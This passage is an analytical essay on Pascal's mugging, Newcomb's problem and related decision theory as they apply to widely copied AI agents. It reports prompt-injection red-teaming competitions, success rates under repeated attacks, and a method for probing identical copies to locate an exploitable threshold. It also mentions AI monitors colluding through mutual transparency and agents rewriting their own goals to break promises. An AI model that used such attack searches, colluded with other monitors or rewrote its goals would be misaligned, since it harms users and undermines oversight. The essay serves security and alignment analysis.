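For a street robber, c is high. Suppose he runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of a prison sentence that he would pay $10,000 to avoid. That risk alone makes c $10, before counting his time or the chance that the victim hits back. Demanding $5 would lose him money even if everyone paid. If he demands a wallet with $100 in it, he needs to succeed more than one time in ten. Neighbours also remember a man who threatens people, which raises c further. A person can therefore be quite safe from muggers without any firm policy, because the law and the physical danger deter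 most of them.

A message to an AI system might cost a hundredth of a cent, and the sender may be anonymous and in another country. If d is $5, c ÷ d is 0.0001 ÷ 5, or 1 in 50,000. An agent that refuses 99.9% of such messages, which would be impressive in a person, is still profitable to mug. If the agent can transfer $5,000, it has to refuse all but one message in 50 million to make mugging unprofitable.

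A mugger can make a threat bigger with no extra effort, since 3^^^^3 is as easy to type as 3. Another commenter noted that a being who really could destroy vast populations would benefit from exaggerating its powers and asking for $6 or $10, so a victim known to pay can expect the demand d to rise too. A mugger who intends to follow through also bears the cost k of carrying out the threat if the victim refuses, so the threat is worth making only if qd exceeds c + (1 − q)k. A bluffer never bears k, and it may be trivial for someone with magic powers.

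### The sincere mugger

A policy of refusing deters people who make threats for profit. It doesn't deter a mugger who will carry out his threat whether or not threats pay, and if the calculation puts no limit on the stakes, that mugger outweighs all the others. Suppose an AI receives a billion demands a year, each for $5. By refusing them all it keeps $5 billion, which could save a million lives if a good charity can save one for $5,000. Now suppose there is a 10⁻³⁰ chance that one of the billion muggers is sincere and has 10¹⁰⁰ lives in his power. Refusing everyone then loses 10⁷⁰ lives in expectation, far more than the million it could save, even though the policy turns out better in almost every possible world.

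Powerful muggers may respond to incentives too. A being that can simulate 3^^^^3 people can probably predict whether its victim will pay, and it may not bother to create those people for a threat that is sure to fail. In that case, a policy of refusal saves an enormous number of lives. But then the stakes are enormous on both sides, and the agent's choice again depends on whether one far-fetched possibility, a powerful mugger who responds to incentives, is slightly more likely than another, a powerful mugger who doesn't.

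Policy reasoning is much more useful to an agent whose utility has a ceiling. Such an agent would refuse the mugger from outside the Matrix anyway, but could still be tempted to pay an ordinary extortionist. Suppose criminals lock a hospital's records and will almost certainly unlock them for a fee. Paying saves ten lives now but encourages attacks on two more hospitals that will kill ten people each. These numbers are all believable, so a ceiling or a sceptical prior makes no difference, and the agent should refuse because of the later attacks.

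### Offers

Bostrom's mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. A policy of refusing promises has a drawback that refusing threats doesn't, because it can also discourage offers the agent would want. Fraudulent offers, like threats, are worth making when qd exceeds c. People usually protect themselves by paying on delivery, which leaves a fraudster with nothing and is little trouble for an honest benefactor. Pascal could have asked the mugger to produce the 1,000 quadrillion happy days first and keep one of them as his fee. This wouldn't satisfy an unbounded maximizer, though, because there is some chance that the mugger is honest but can only accept payment in advance.

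Promises and threats are hard to believe when whoever makes them will gain nothing by carrying them out. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a game in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) wants a woman called Alice to be nice to it. It can promise to reward her if she is nice or threaten to punish her if she isn't, but she has no reason to believe either, because once she has acted, the AGI gains nothing by keeping its word. The same applies to both kinds of mugger. Once Pascal has handed over his wallet, the mugger has no reason to come back with the reward, and once a victim has refused, a mugger who threatened to kill people gains nothing by doing so. These are good grounds for doubt, but they lower the probability that the mugger will keep his word by only a finite amount, which he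 can offset by promising or threatening more.

It can also be hard to tell an offer from a threat. Suppose a stranger says that 3^^^^3 people are about to die in a disaster and that he will rescue them for $5. If he arranged the disaster, this is a threat, and refusing discourages him from arranging another. If he had nothing to do with it, refusing just lets them die. An agent that counts only lives sees the same number at stake in both cases, and it may be unable to tell which one it is in.

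### A million tries

Suppose an agent has a flaw that makes it give in to one mugging attempt in a million. Over a million independent attempts, the chance that it gives in at least once is about 63%, by the same arithmetic as for the billion missiles. A person with this flaw who faces ten attempts in her life has about a 1-in-100,000 chance of ever giving in, so she would probably never discover the flaw.

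OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If one user in a thousand makes one such try each week, there are 1.2 million tries a week, with about a 70% chance of at least one success each week and about 62 successes expected over a year. For the service to be as safe in a year as the person is in a lifetime, the flaw would have to show up in fewer than one try in 6 trillion.

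In practice, adversaries also learn from their failures. Suppose a program ignores any chance below a fixed threshold, somewhere between 1 and 10⁻³⁰, and an adversary wants to find that threshold. He offers a bet with a stated chance of 10⁻¹⁵. If the program takes the bet seriously, the threshold is lower, and if it ignores the bet, the threshold is higher. Each answer halves the remaining range of exponents. After twelve offers he knows the threshold to within about 2%, and can design threats with stated chances just above it.

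A person would become suspicious after three or four such offers, and her answers wouldn't reveal her neighbour's threshold. Copies of a program all have the same threshold. If they don't share memories, the adversary can make each of his twelve offers to a different copy, so that none notices anything odd, and then use the result on all the others. If he has his own copy, he can do the whole search in private. Choosing the threshold at random each time would make his results less reliable, but he needs only an offer that succeeds often enough for qd to exceed c. Letting the copies tell each other about the offers they receive and limiting how many offers anyone can make would help more, since both raise c.

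The same kind of search can find unintended flaws that nobody knows about. A rule that gives the right answer in every case is safe from this search, but few real systems have such a rule.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provided early evidence that a very strong program can have such flaws. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go systems, at superhuman settings. The programs won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The method also worked on superhuman Go programs it had not been trained against, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. The underlying weakness remained after the researchers trained KataGo to resist the attack.

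Two years later, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training programs on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the weakness, training them through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and changing the design of the neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one.

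Go should be an easy game in which to build a robust program, because the rules are fixed and every opponent is trying to win. But KataGo's success against opponents who played good Go was a poor guide to how it would do against one that had practised on KataGo itself. An AI could likewise handle ordinary threats better than any person and still be vulnerable to an adversary that had practised on it.

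### Public competitions

Language models have faced attacks from far more people. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions with prizes for making AI agents break their rules in simulated tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025, with 22 models and 44 scenarios. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or roughly 1 in 29, succeeded. The organizers then reran a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, and most of the models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

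*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition in which people tried to attack AI agents through instructions hidden in material the agents read while working, such as emails or web pages. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a US government summary, stresses that every model failed at least once and that the models differed sharply.

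For each model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of tries, so the attackers weren't running out of flaws to find. More capable models weren't reliably safer either, since the correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its failure rate was weak and not statistically significant. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. The competition was easier for attackers than real life because they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, though they warn that even a low rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day.

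Some participants tried something close to a mugging, promising the model a reward or threatening it with punishment. These attempts succeeded about 4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. The difference is hard to interpret because most attempts combined several approaches and the figures don't separate promises from threats.

Other tests measure how often an attacker succeeds when allowed repeated tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for one, ten and 100 tries. VentureBeat does the same for the model's successor, Opus 4.6, when it operates a computer through the screen without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) covers newer models. The last column below gives the rate we would expect if every try were independent and equally likely to succeed.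 The rows do not rank the models, because the tests differ.

| Model | One try | Repeated tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

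Persistence helps the attacker in every row, but less than the simple formula predicts, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. In one restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. An average success rate overstates the danger in the hardest settings and understates it in the easiest ones, which an adversary can choose to target.

### The price of a flaw

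An attacker who finds a reusable flaw pays for the search once and can then exploit every copy. If the search costs F and he uses the result N times, the attack is worthwhile when

Nqd > F + Nc.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI has estimated F for four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's search for methods that would get a model to comply with more than three-quarters of the dangerous requests in a given field. Finding one that worked in every field cost $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

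These tests concerned safeguards against misuse, and demands for money may be easier or harder to resist. But if the same prices applied to a flaw that earned a mugger $5 each time, with c close to zero, he would recover $58 after 12 successes and $14,000 after 2,800. Both are small numbers of successes for a service with a billion users. A defence that is expensive to break may therefore be enough to protect one person but still be worth breaking for a mugger who can use the same flaw against every user.

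### A refusal that others can check

Being readable also has an advantage. Muggers may not believe a person who announces that she never pays, because paying is her best option once there is a gun at her head. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could do better by changing its own goals to include an enormous dislike of yielding to blackmail, in a way that convinces potential blackmailers. The change serves even the AGI's old goals, because the blackmail stops. This works only if the AGI cares how others will treat it and they can observe its goals at least in part. In the model above, blackmailers can see that q is zero, so a threat isn't worth even a hundredth of a cent to them.

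A policy of refusing can deter a mugger only if he checks for it, and checking may take more effort than sending a threat when messages are easy to send. He might threaten every agent he can reach and profit from those that pay. An agent that always refuses would still receive his threats, though it would lose only the time it takes to read them. It would be better protected if most other agents refused too.

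Miller and colleagues also point out that an agent able to rewrite itself has less reason to protect its reputation. It can break a promise and then change its goals so that future partners will trust it. A blackmailer might likewise hope that enough pressure will make an agent remove a refusal it wrote into its goals. Anyone who can read the agent's policy can also read its exceptions. If the agent refuses all threats except those above some threshold, the mugger can look up the threshold instead of making twelve offers to find it.

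### One correction for every copy

A developer can correct every copy of a program at once, whereas people learn to resist a new fraud one victim at a time. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that rebuilt versions of several attacks, which earlier papers had found successful, failed in all 40 tries on newer models, even when the models had only minimal instructions. The resistance therefore seems to lie in the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which all its copies share. But 40 tries is a small sample, and a determined attacker would have adapted the attacks instead of repeating them.

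Developers can search for flaws on a large scale too. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained against a range of models. Its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held six rounds of its public competition on hidden instructions between late 2025 and August 2026, and a larger three-week contest with prizes for finding flaws has followed. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its own tests was of a type that already has a defence.

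The results have improved quickly. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 web-browsing scenarios, although OpenAI had conceded the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. If each scenario is one independent trial, a perfect record is still compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. Anthropic has since described a newer model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on Gray Swan's benchmark.

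Developers can correct a flaw only after someone notices it, and attackers have good reason to hide it. In nearly all the scenarios Dziemian and colleagues tested, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer gave the user no hint of it. Suppose a flaw works half the time, attackers use it 10,000 times a day, and the developer takes two days to find and fix it. If each successful attack takes $5, the total loss is $50,000, which a large company could easily absorb. But if the agent controls something it can give away only once, the first successful attack may do all the damage before anyone can fix the flaw.

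## Does Newcomb's problem disappear because people are hard to predict?

A mugger who can read an agent's policy knows whether a threat will work. The predictor in Newcomb's problem can also read the agent's policy, but uses it only to decide whether to put $1 million in the opaque box. Causal reasoning favours taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed, while evidential reasoning favours taking only the opaque box because people who do so nearly always find the million.

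Many people, including some of Gardner's readers, decline to choose between these arguments because they doubt that anyone could predict their choice, and some philosophers agree. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes two of them. Arif Ahmed writes of a situation that "never has faced and never will face any real person", and J. L. Mackie thought that no conceivable situation fits the whole description. If they are right, a person never needs to know which argument is sound.

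### How accurate the predictor must be

The dismissal assumes that the predictor has to be almost infallible. Let x be the small prize, z the large one and R the chance that the forecast is right. Evidential reasoning favours one box when

R × z > x + (1 − R) × z, which means R > 1/2 + x ÷ 2z.

With $1,000 and $1 million in the boxes, taking one box has the higher expected value if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so 1,002 correct forecasts out of 2,000 would be enough. At 60%, taking one box has an expected value of $600,000 and taking both has $401,000. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at that accuracy, but Neal suspects that many people would take one.

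A predictor could do this well without reading minds. In one of Neal's examples, four-fifths of people belong to a group in which 5% would take one box, and the rest to a group in which 55% would. The predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right about 77% of the people who take one box and 77% of those who take two. To learn the percentages, it would first have to trick a sample of people into believing that they faced a proven predictor, which would be expensive and unethical but wouldn't require new technology.

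The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran a similar experiment in 1992. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had studied their answers to earlier questions and predicted their choice, though no such program existed. 65% took one box. The researchers later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. That figure probably overstates the rule's accuracy, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people. The experiment also put only about a dollar at stake.

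A better reply for people is that the statistics may not apply to them. Neal discusses a philosophy student whom the predictor asks only whether she studies philosophy. If she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Both arguments then imply that she should take both boxes. A determined predictor could prevent this by keeping its categories secret, or by basing them on traits that people can't assess in themselves, such as brain volume.

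Neal concludes that Newcomb's problem could really happen, and that you should take both boxes when the predictor judges people by category. He supports this with an impersonal version, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, based on what most people would do. Either everyone finds the million or nobody does, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Your choice is still evidence of what most people do, and so of what is in the box, but it is hard to see why you should give up $1,000 to get that evidence.

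### When others can copy the agent

Neal thinks that a predictor could reach 99.99% accuracy with a person only by simulating her thoughts in detail. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of her, and a small error might make the copy decide differently. But anyone with an exact copy of a program on a digital computer can run it in the same artificial surroundings on a faster machine, and predict the original's decision perfectly before the original starts to think.

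This can change what a causal agent should do, because the agent may not know whether it is the original or the copy. If it is the copy, its choice determines whether the million goes into the box. Suppose it gives a probability of c to being the copy, and wants the original to end up with as much money as possible. Taking one box gains $1 million if it is the copy and loses $1,000 if it is the original, so it should take one box when

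c × 1,000,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000.

This holds whenever c is above 1 in 1,001. If the two possibilities are equally likely, taking one box is better by $499,500 on average, and the causal and evidential rules agree.

The result depends on whether the copy cares what happens to the original. Neal finds it bizarre to suppose that a simulated person would not care about the real one. A program designed to put money into a particular account would have the same goal whether it was the copy or the original, but a program that valued only what happened during its own run might not. Neal also warns that the right answer for an AI may differ from the right answer for a person, because it is unclear whether two identical runs are two conscious beings or one.

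The argument that the agent might be a simulated copy doesn't apply if the predictor reads the agent's code without running it. If the code contains a line telling the agent to take both boxes, the predictor can forecast the choice by finding that line. No simulated copy exists in this case, so a causal agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

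The predictor can also be another player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs:

| Your choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns you one more point whatever the other player does. But an exact copy of you with the same information will make the same choice as you. Two causal agents defect and get 1 each, while two evidential agents cooperate and get 3 each. If the players match only with probability m, the expected value is 3m for cooperating and 4 − 3m for defecting, so evidential reasoning favours cooperation when m is above two-thirds. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), most of the philosophical literature concerns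 exact copies and discusses other agents only informally.

Programs that can read each other can cooperate without evidential reasoning. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative program, which goes back to a 1984 paper by R. Preston McAfee, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Two copies get 3 each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. But adding a single comment to one copy's code makes both defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

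Oesterheld has proposed a sturdier program, which follows two instructions:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do whatever it does.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε set to 10%. The first program usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. At each level, the program has a 10% chance of stopping and cooperating, so the chain almost certainly ends, after ten levels on average. Every earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation, and both players get 3.

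A player who submits a program that always defects will get 4 points when the other program cooperates under its first instruction, and 1 point the rest of the time. That averages

4ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε,

or 1.3 points when ε is 10%. Defecting doesn't pay as long as ε is no more than two-thirds.

Another kind of program cooperates only if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Here, S is the statement "this program cooperates with its copy". If S is provable, the program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. By Löb's theorem, a proof of S therefore exists, so both copies cooperate. Oesterheld shows that proof-seeking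 programs also cooperate with the program that runs its opponent, even though the two kinds of program work differently.

A causal agent has good reason to submit one of these programs, because its choice of program causally affects how the other program responds. People can't do this because they can't hand over a readable copy of their own decision-making. In this case, an agent with open code can solve a problem that two strangers who follow the causal rule can't.

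### Knowing one's own urges

Defenders of evidential decision theory have a remedy for cases like Nozick's fatal gene, but it depends on self-knowledge. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Since smoking is evidence of the lesion, a simple evidential agent gives up cigarettes, even though quitting doesn't improve its health.

The philosopher Ellery Eells answered with what is now called the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, someone who notices the urge already has the evidence that smoking would provide. For example, say half of people have the lesion. The urge affects 90% of those with it and 10% of those without it, and 80% of people with the urge smoke, compared with 20% of the rest. Then 74% of smokers have the lesion, against 26% of non-smokers. But among people who feel the urge, 90% have the lesion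 whether they smoke or not. Someone who knows she has the urge can therefore smoke without getting any further evidence that she has the lesion.

Better introspection strengthens this defence. A person may not notice a faint urge, but a program with a complete record of its inclinations could find it and take it into account. But the defence works only if the lesion acts through something the agent can notice before it decides. Neal imagines a lesion that affects which decision rule people adopt, so that everyone wants to smoke but only those with the lesion think it rational. Eells thought this impossible among rational people, because they would all use the correct rule. Neal replies that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show how easily careful people get decision theory wrong.

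Introspection doesn't help when the predictor computes the decision itself. A program can examine every urge and intermediate step, but until the calculation ends, either answer would still be new evidence about what its copy did, and by the time it ends, the agent has decided. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) gives a case in which even perfect self-knowledge fails. An honest, all-knowing blackmailer tells an agent that either it will send him $100 or it has a lesion that will harm it later, but not both. An evidential agent pays because paying would be evidence that it has no lesion, even though paying can't cure one.

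### Binding oneself beforehand

A causal agent can get the million if it learns about the predictor before the predictor makes its forecast. Suppose the agent signs a contract to pay a stranger $2,000 if it ever takes both boxes. Taking both would leave it $1,000 worse off than taking one, so it will take one, and a predictor who knows about the contract will fill the opaque box. Signing before the forecast therefore causes the million to be there, but signing afterwards gives up $1,000 without changing what is in the box.

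People seldom get advance notice of a prediction, but an agent that can rewrite itself could prepare for every future predictor at once. Casper observes that a causal agent would want to overwrite its own code for this reason. However, it would only want to influence predictions made after the change. If it rewrites itself on Monday, it has no causal reason to take only one box from a predictor that copied it on Sunday. It would therefore write in an exception for predictors with old copies. The Sunday predictor would foresee this exception by running its copy, and would leave the box empty. A widely distributed program may have thousands of old copies, a problem that people don't face.

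### Honest faces

The philosopher David Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that people don't need contracts, because others can partly see what they are like. Gauthier called us translucent, meaning that others can read our dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Frank thought that emotions such as guilt make us keep our word, and that blushes and expressions that are hard to fake reveal those emotions. If that is right, people can benefit from being honest even when cheating would go unnoticed, because honest people find more partners.

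We can use the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma to work out how easy to read people must be for honesty to be the better policy. Suppose people cooperate only with those they judge to be honest, and judge correctly with probability r. Two honest people sometimes misjudge each other, so each gets 1 + 2r on average. A cheat whom others can read equally well gets 4 − 3r. Honest people do better than such cheats when r is above 60%, and people who have talked for a while may be able to judge each other that accurately. But a cheat who looks exactly as honest as everyone else gets 1 + 3r, which is always more than an honest person gets.

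A superhuman agent that deceives well would be like the undetectable cheat, and under this argument it would have no reason to be honest. If its code is open and others can read it perfectly, r is 1, and the agent does better by being honest, which earns 3 points, than by cheating, which earns 1. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) lists credible commitment among the things that reading an opponent's code makes possible. But others must still be sure that the code they see is the code that will run, and they may not be able to predict from a neural network's weights how it will behave in an untested situation.

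Most AI systems will fall between these extremes. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) model programs that receive only partial information about each other, such as which company made the other program or how it answered some test questions. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and produced more cooperation in an evolutionary model, where strategies that score well become more common. They warn that AI systems meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

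### Policies instead of acts

The remedies so far change the agent's circumstances but keep the causal and evidential rules. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a different rule. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" A predictor that runs or analyses the agent's program is working out the same function, so if the output is "take one box", the predictor got that answer too and the million is there. The lesion doesn't depend on the function's output, so an agent following this rule smokes without needing the tickle defence.

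An agent that uses updateless decision theory picks the policy that looked best before it made any observations, and follows it whatever it then sees. Casper's example is called counterfactual mugging. An honest predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks you for $1, and on heads it gives you $10 if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50. An updateless agent therefore pays when asked, even though it now knows that the coin landed tails and that paying will only lose it $1.

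In the table below, "policy rule" covers both functional and updateless theories where they agree, and the last row gives the updateless answer.

| Case | Causal rule | Evidential rule | Policy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor reads the code | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion, no noticeable urge | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| Newcomb's problem with the million in plain view | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
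| Counterfactual mugging after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The third row resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. Once in town, a causal or evidential agent has no reason to pay, so a driver who can tell this leaves him in the desert. A functional agent pays and so gets the lift, which Yudkowsky and Soares count in favour of their theory.

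Critics find it hard to accept that a rational agent would turn down $1,000 when it can see the million. Tarsney's complaint about resolute choice applies here too, since it isn't obvious why a plan made in ignorance should override what the agent now knows. A functional agent also needs to know which processes compute its own function. An exact copy clearly does and a forecast based on height and birthplace clearly doesn't, but there is no agreed answer for a simplified model of the agent that is right 80% of the time. The problem is worse for an agent that many others can model, since these may include threateners it will never meet.

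### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box often ask why those who take both aren't rich if their choice is rational. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. Someone who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty could only have had $1,000 or nothing, while someone who takes one box and finds the million could have had $1,001,000. On this view, the one-boxer is richer because the predictor offered him a better choice, just as a healthy non-smoker is lucky not to have the lesion.

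This is a good answer when the predictor relies on facts that the agent's reasoning doesn't affect. Neal also gives an example in which the evidential rule looks foolish. A conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people are conservatives. Her decision to vote would be evidence that other conscientious people are voting, which is bad news for her side. Under the evidential rule, she should therefore stay home to avoid the bad news, even if voting is no burden to her.

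The causal answer is less convincing when the agent could have declined to play. In a game that Casper describes, a predictor with the agent's source code fills two boxes so that the agent loses $1 if it picks the box the predictor expects and wins $3 if it picks the other. At least one box must seem no more than 50% likely to be the predicted one, so a causal agent values that box at ½ × $3 − ½ × $1 = $1 or more. It picks that box and loses $1 every round. If it first has to decide whether to play, it might foresee this and decline, but if its options are one box, the other box or neither, it will take a box every time. A person could toss a coin and win $1 a round on average, but a program can do that only if its random numbers come from a source the predictor can't copy.

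Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, offers a way to tell when each side is right. He writes the problem as a set of equations in which an agent's decision theory may influence the forecast, perhaps through its body language or brain activity. He then asks which theory a policy-maker should teach a whole population to make it richest on average. Let Δ be the increase in the chance of an empty box when people switch from the evidential theory to the causal one. The switch gains each person $1,000 and costs $1,000,000 × Δ on average, so the causal theory does better only when

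Δ < 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.001.

This separates a forecast's accuracy from what the forecast depends on. A predictor that uses only birthplace and height might be right 77% of the time, but changing people's decision theory wouldn't change its forecasts. Δ is then zero, and the causal theory earns $1,000 more than the evidential theory. If the predictor reads the agent's code, Δ is 1, and the evidential theory earns $1 million while the causal theory earns $1,000. Sjölander assumes that agents have accurate beliefs about their situation, and that the predictor is accurate enough for the evidential theory to favour taking one box.

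A causal theorist can accept all this and still say that taking both boxes is rational once their contents are fixed, because choosing a policy in advance is a different problem. But an AI's designer does choose in advance, before any predictor reads the program. So even by the causal rule, a designer who expects such predictors should build an agent that takes one box.

### An agent that evaluates policies

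Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, have built a small agent that chooses in this way. Where an infra-Bayesian agent can't put probabilities on its hypotheses, it keeps a set of them and picks the policy whose worst expected result is best. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold $1 and up to $10. The agent considers a range of policies, each of which takes one box with some probability p. A predictor of accuracy α reads the chosen policy and forecasts one box with probability

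p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

If the predictor's accuracy, α, is 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 on average, and always taking both earns $2. When the small prize is a tenth of the large one, taking one box is the better policy if α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each level of accuracy.

The result shows that the design works as intended, but the test wasn't hard. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. It succeeded because it treated the forecast as dependent on its policy. But Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result that ordinary learning agents, which estimate the value of each action from experience, may never reach the best policy in problems like Newcomb's. This is because they can settle only on a policy that still looks best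 once they expect to follow it.

Their agent did have to learn in a separate experiment with two levers, where the lever that gave rewards more often was sometimes a trap that could lose the agent 1,000 points. In one condition, 99% of the simulated worlds contained the trap, but an ordinary Bayesian agent started out 99% sure that there wasn't one. It typically ended about 610 points short of the best possible score, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of the worlds were safe, and the Bayesian agent's starting beliefs were correct, the infra-Bayesian agent ended about 40 points short because of its caution, compared with less than 1 for the Bayesian agent. Nobody was predicting the agent's choices in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether such an agent could discover for itself that someone is reading its policy.

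## Is an agent safe from threateners it has never met?

An acausal threat comes from an agent that the victim never meets or hears from, and it works only because each can predict the other. The predictor in Newcomb's problem might be able to make such a threat if it wanted something from the people it predicts. Most people would say they can safely ignore a threat nobody has sent them, and they are right, mainly because of two human limits.

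### A threat without a message

Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains the idea with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will run in the future. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice has his code, so she knows this before he exists. If she is certain he will run one day, she has a reason to leave the money. Bob has a reason to punish only if he predicts that Alice will foresee the punishment and pay to avoid it.

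If Bob follows the causal rule, his threat isn't credible. By the time he runs, Alice has either paid or not, and punishing her would waste resources. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. A Bob who chooses by policy might punish her anyway, because his policy also determines what she sees when she reads the code.

The threat depends heavily on how well Alice can read him. Suppose Bob gains d if she pays, and punishing her costs him k. Let a be the chance that she takes him for a punisher if he is one, and b the chance that she takes him for one if he isn't. If she pays with probability q whenever she thinks he would punish her, Bob does better as a real punisher only when

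q(a − b)d > (1 − qa)k.

The left side is the extra money Bob gets by meaning his threat, and the right side is the expected cost of punishing Alice when she doesn't pay. If Alice reads him perfectly and always gives in, a and q are 1 and b is 0, so he collects the money and never has to punish her. If she can't tell a punisher from a bluffer, then a equals b, the left side is zero, and Bob gains nothing by meaning the threat.

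### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko applied this reasoning to a future superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's considered values. Roko suggested that such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, so it might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had thought about the argument would be the most likely targets. Roko offered this as a reason never to build such an AI. The idea became known as a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument supposedly put people in danger.

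Most commenters rejected Roko's scenario. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. The ban drew attention to the idea and led outsiders to assume that the site's users believed it. Yudkowsky later said that the scenario was "obviously wrong" and that he had worried about possible variants.

In 2014 he offered the reassurance that nobody on Earth knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. He added that an AI would much rather have people believe in the punishment than spend resources carrying it out. In the formula, a equals b for humans, because what someone today imagines about a future AI doesn't depend on what that AI's code turns out to contain. The AI therefore gains nothing by punishing them.

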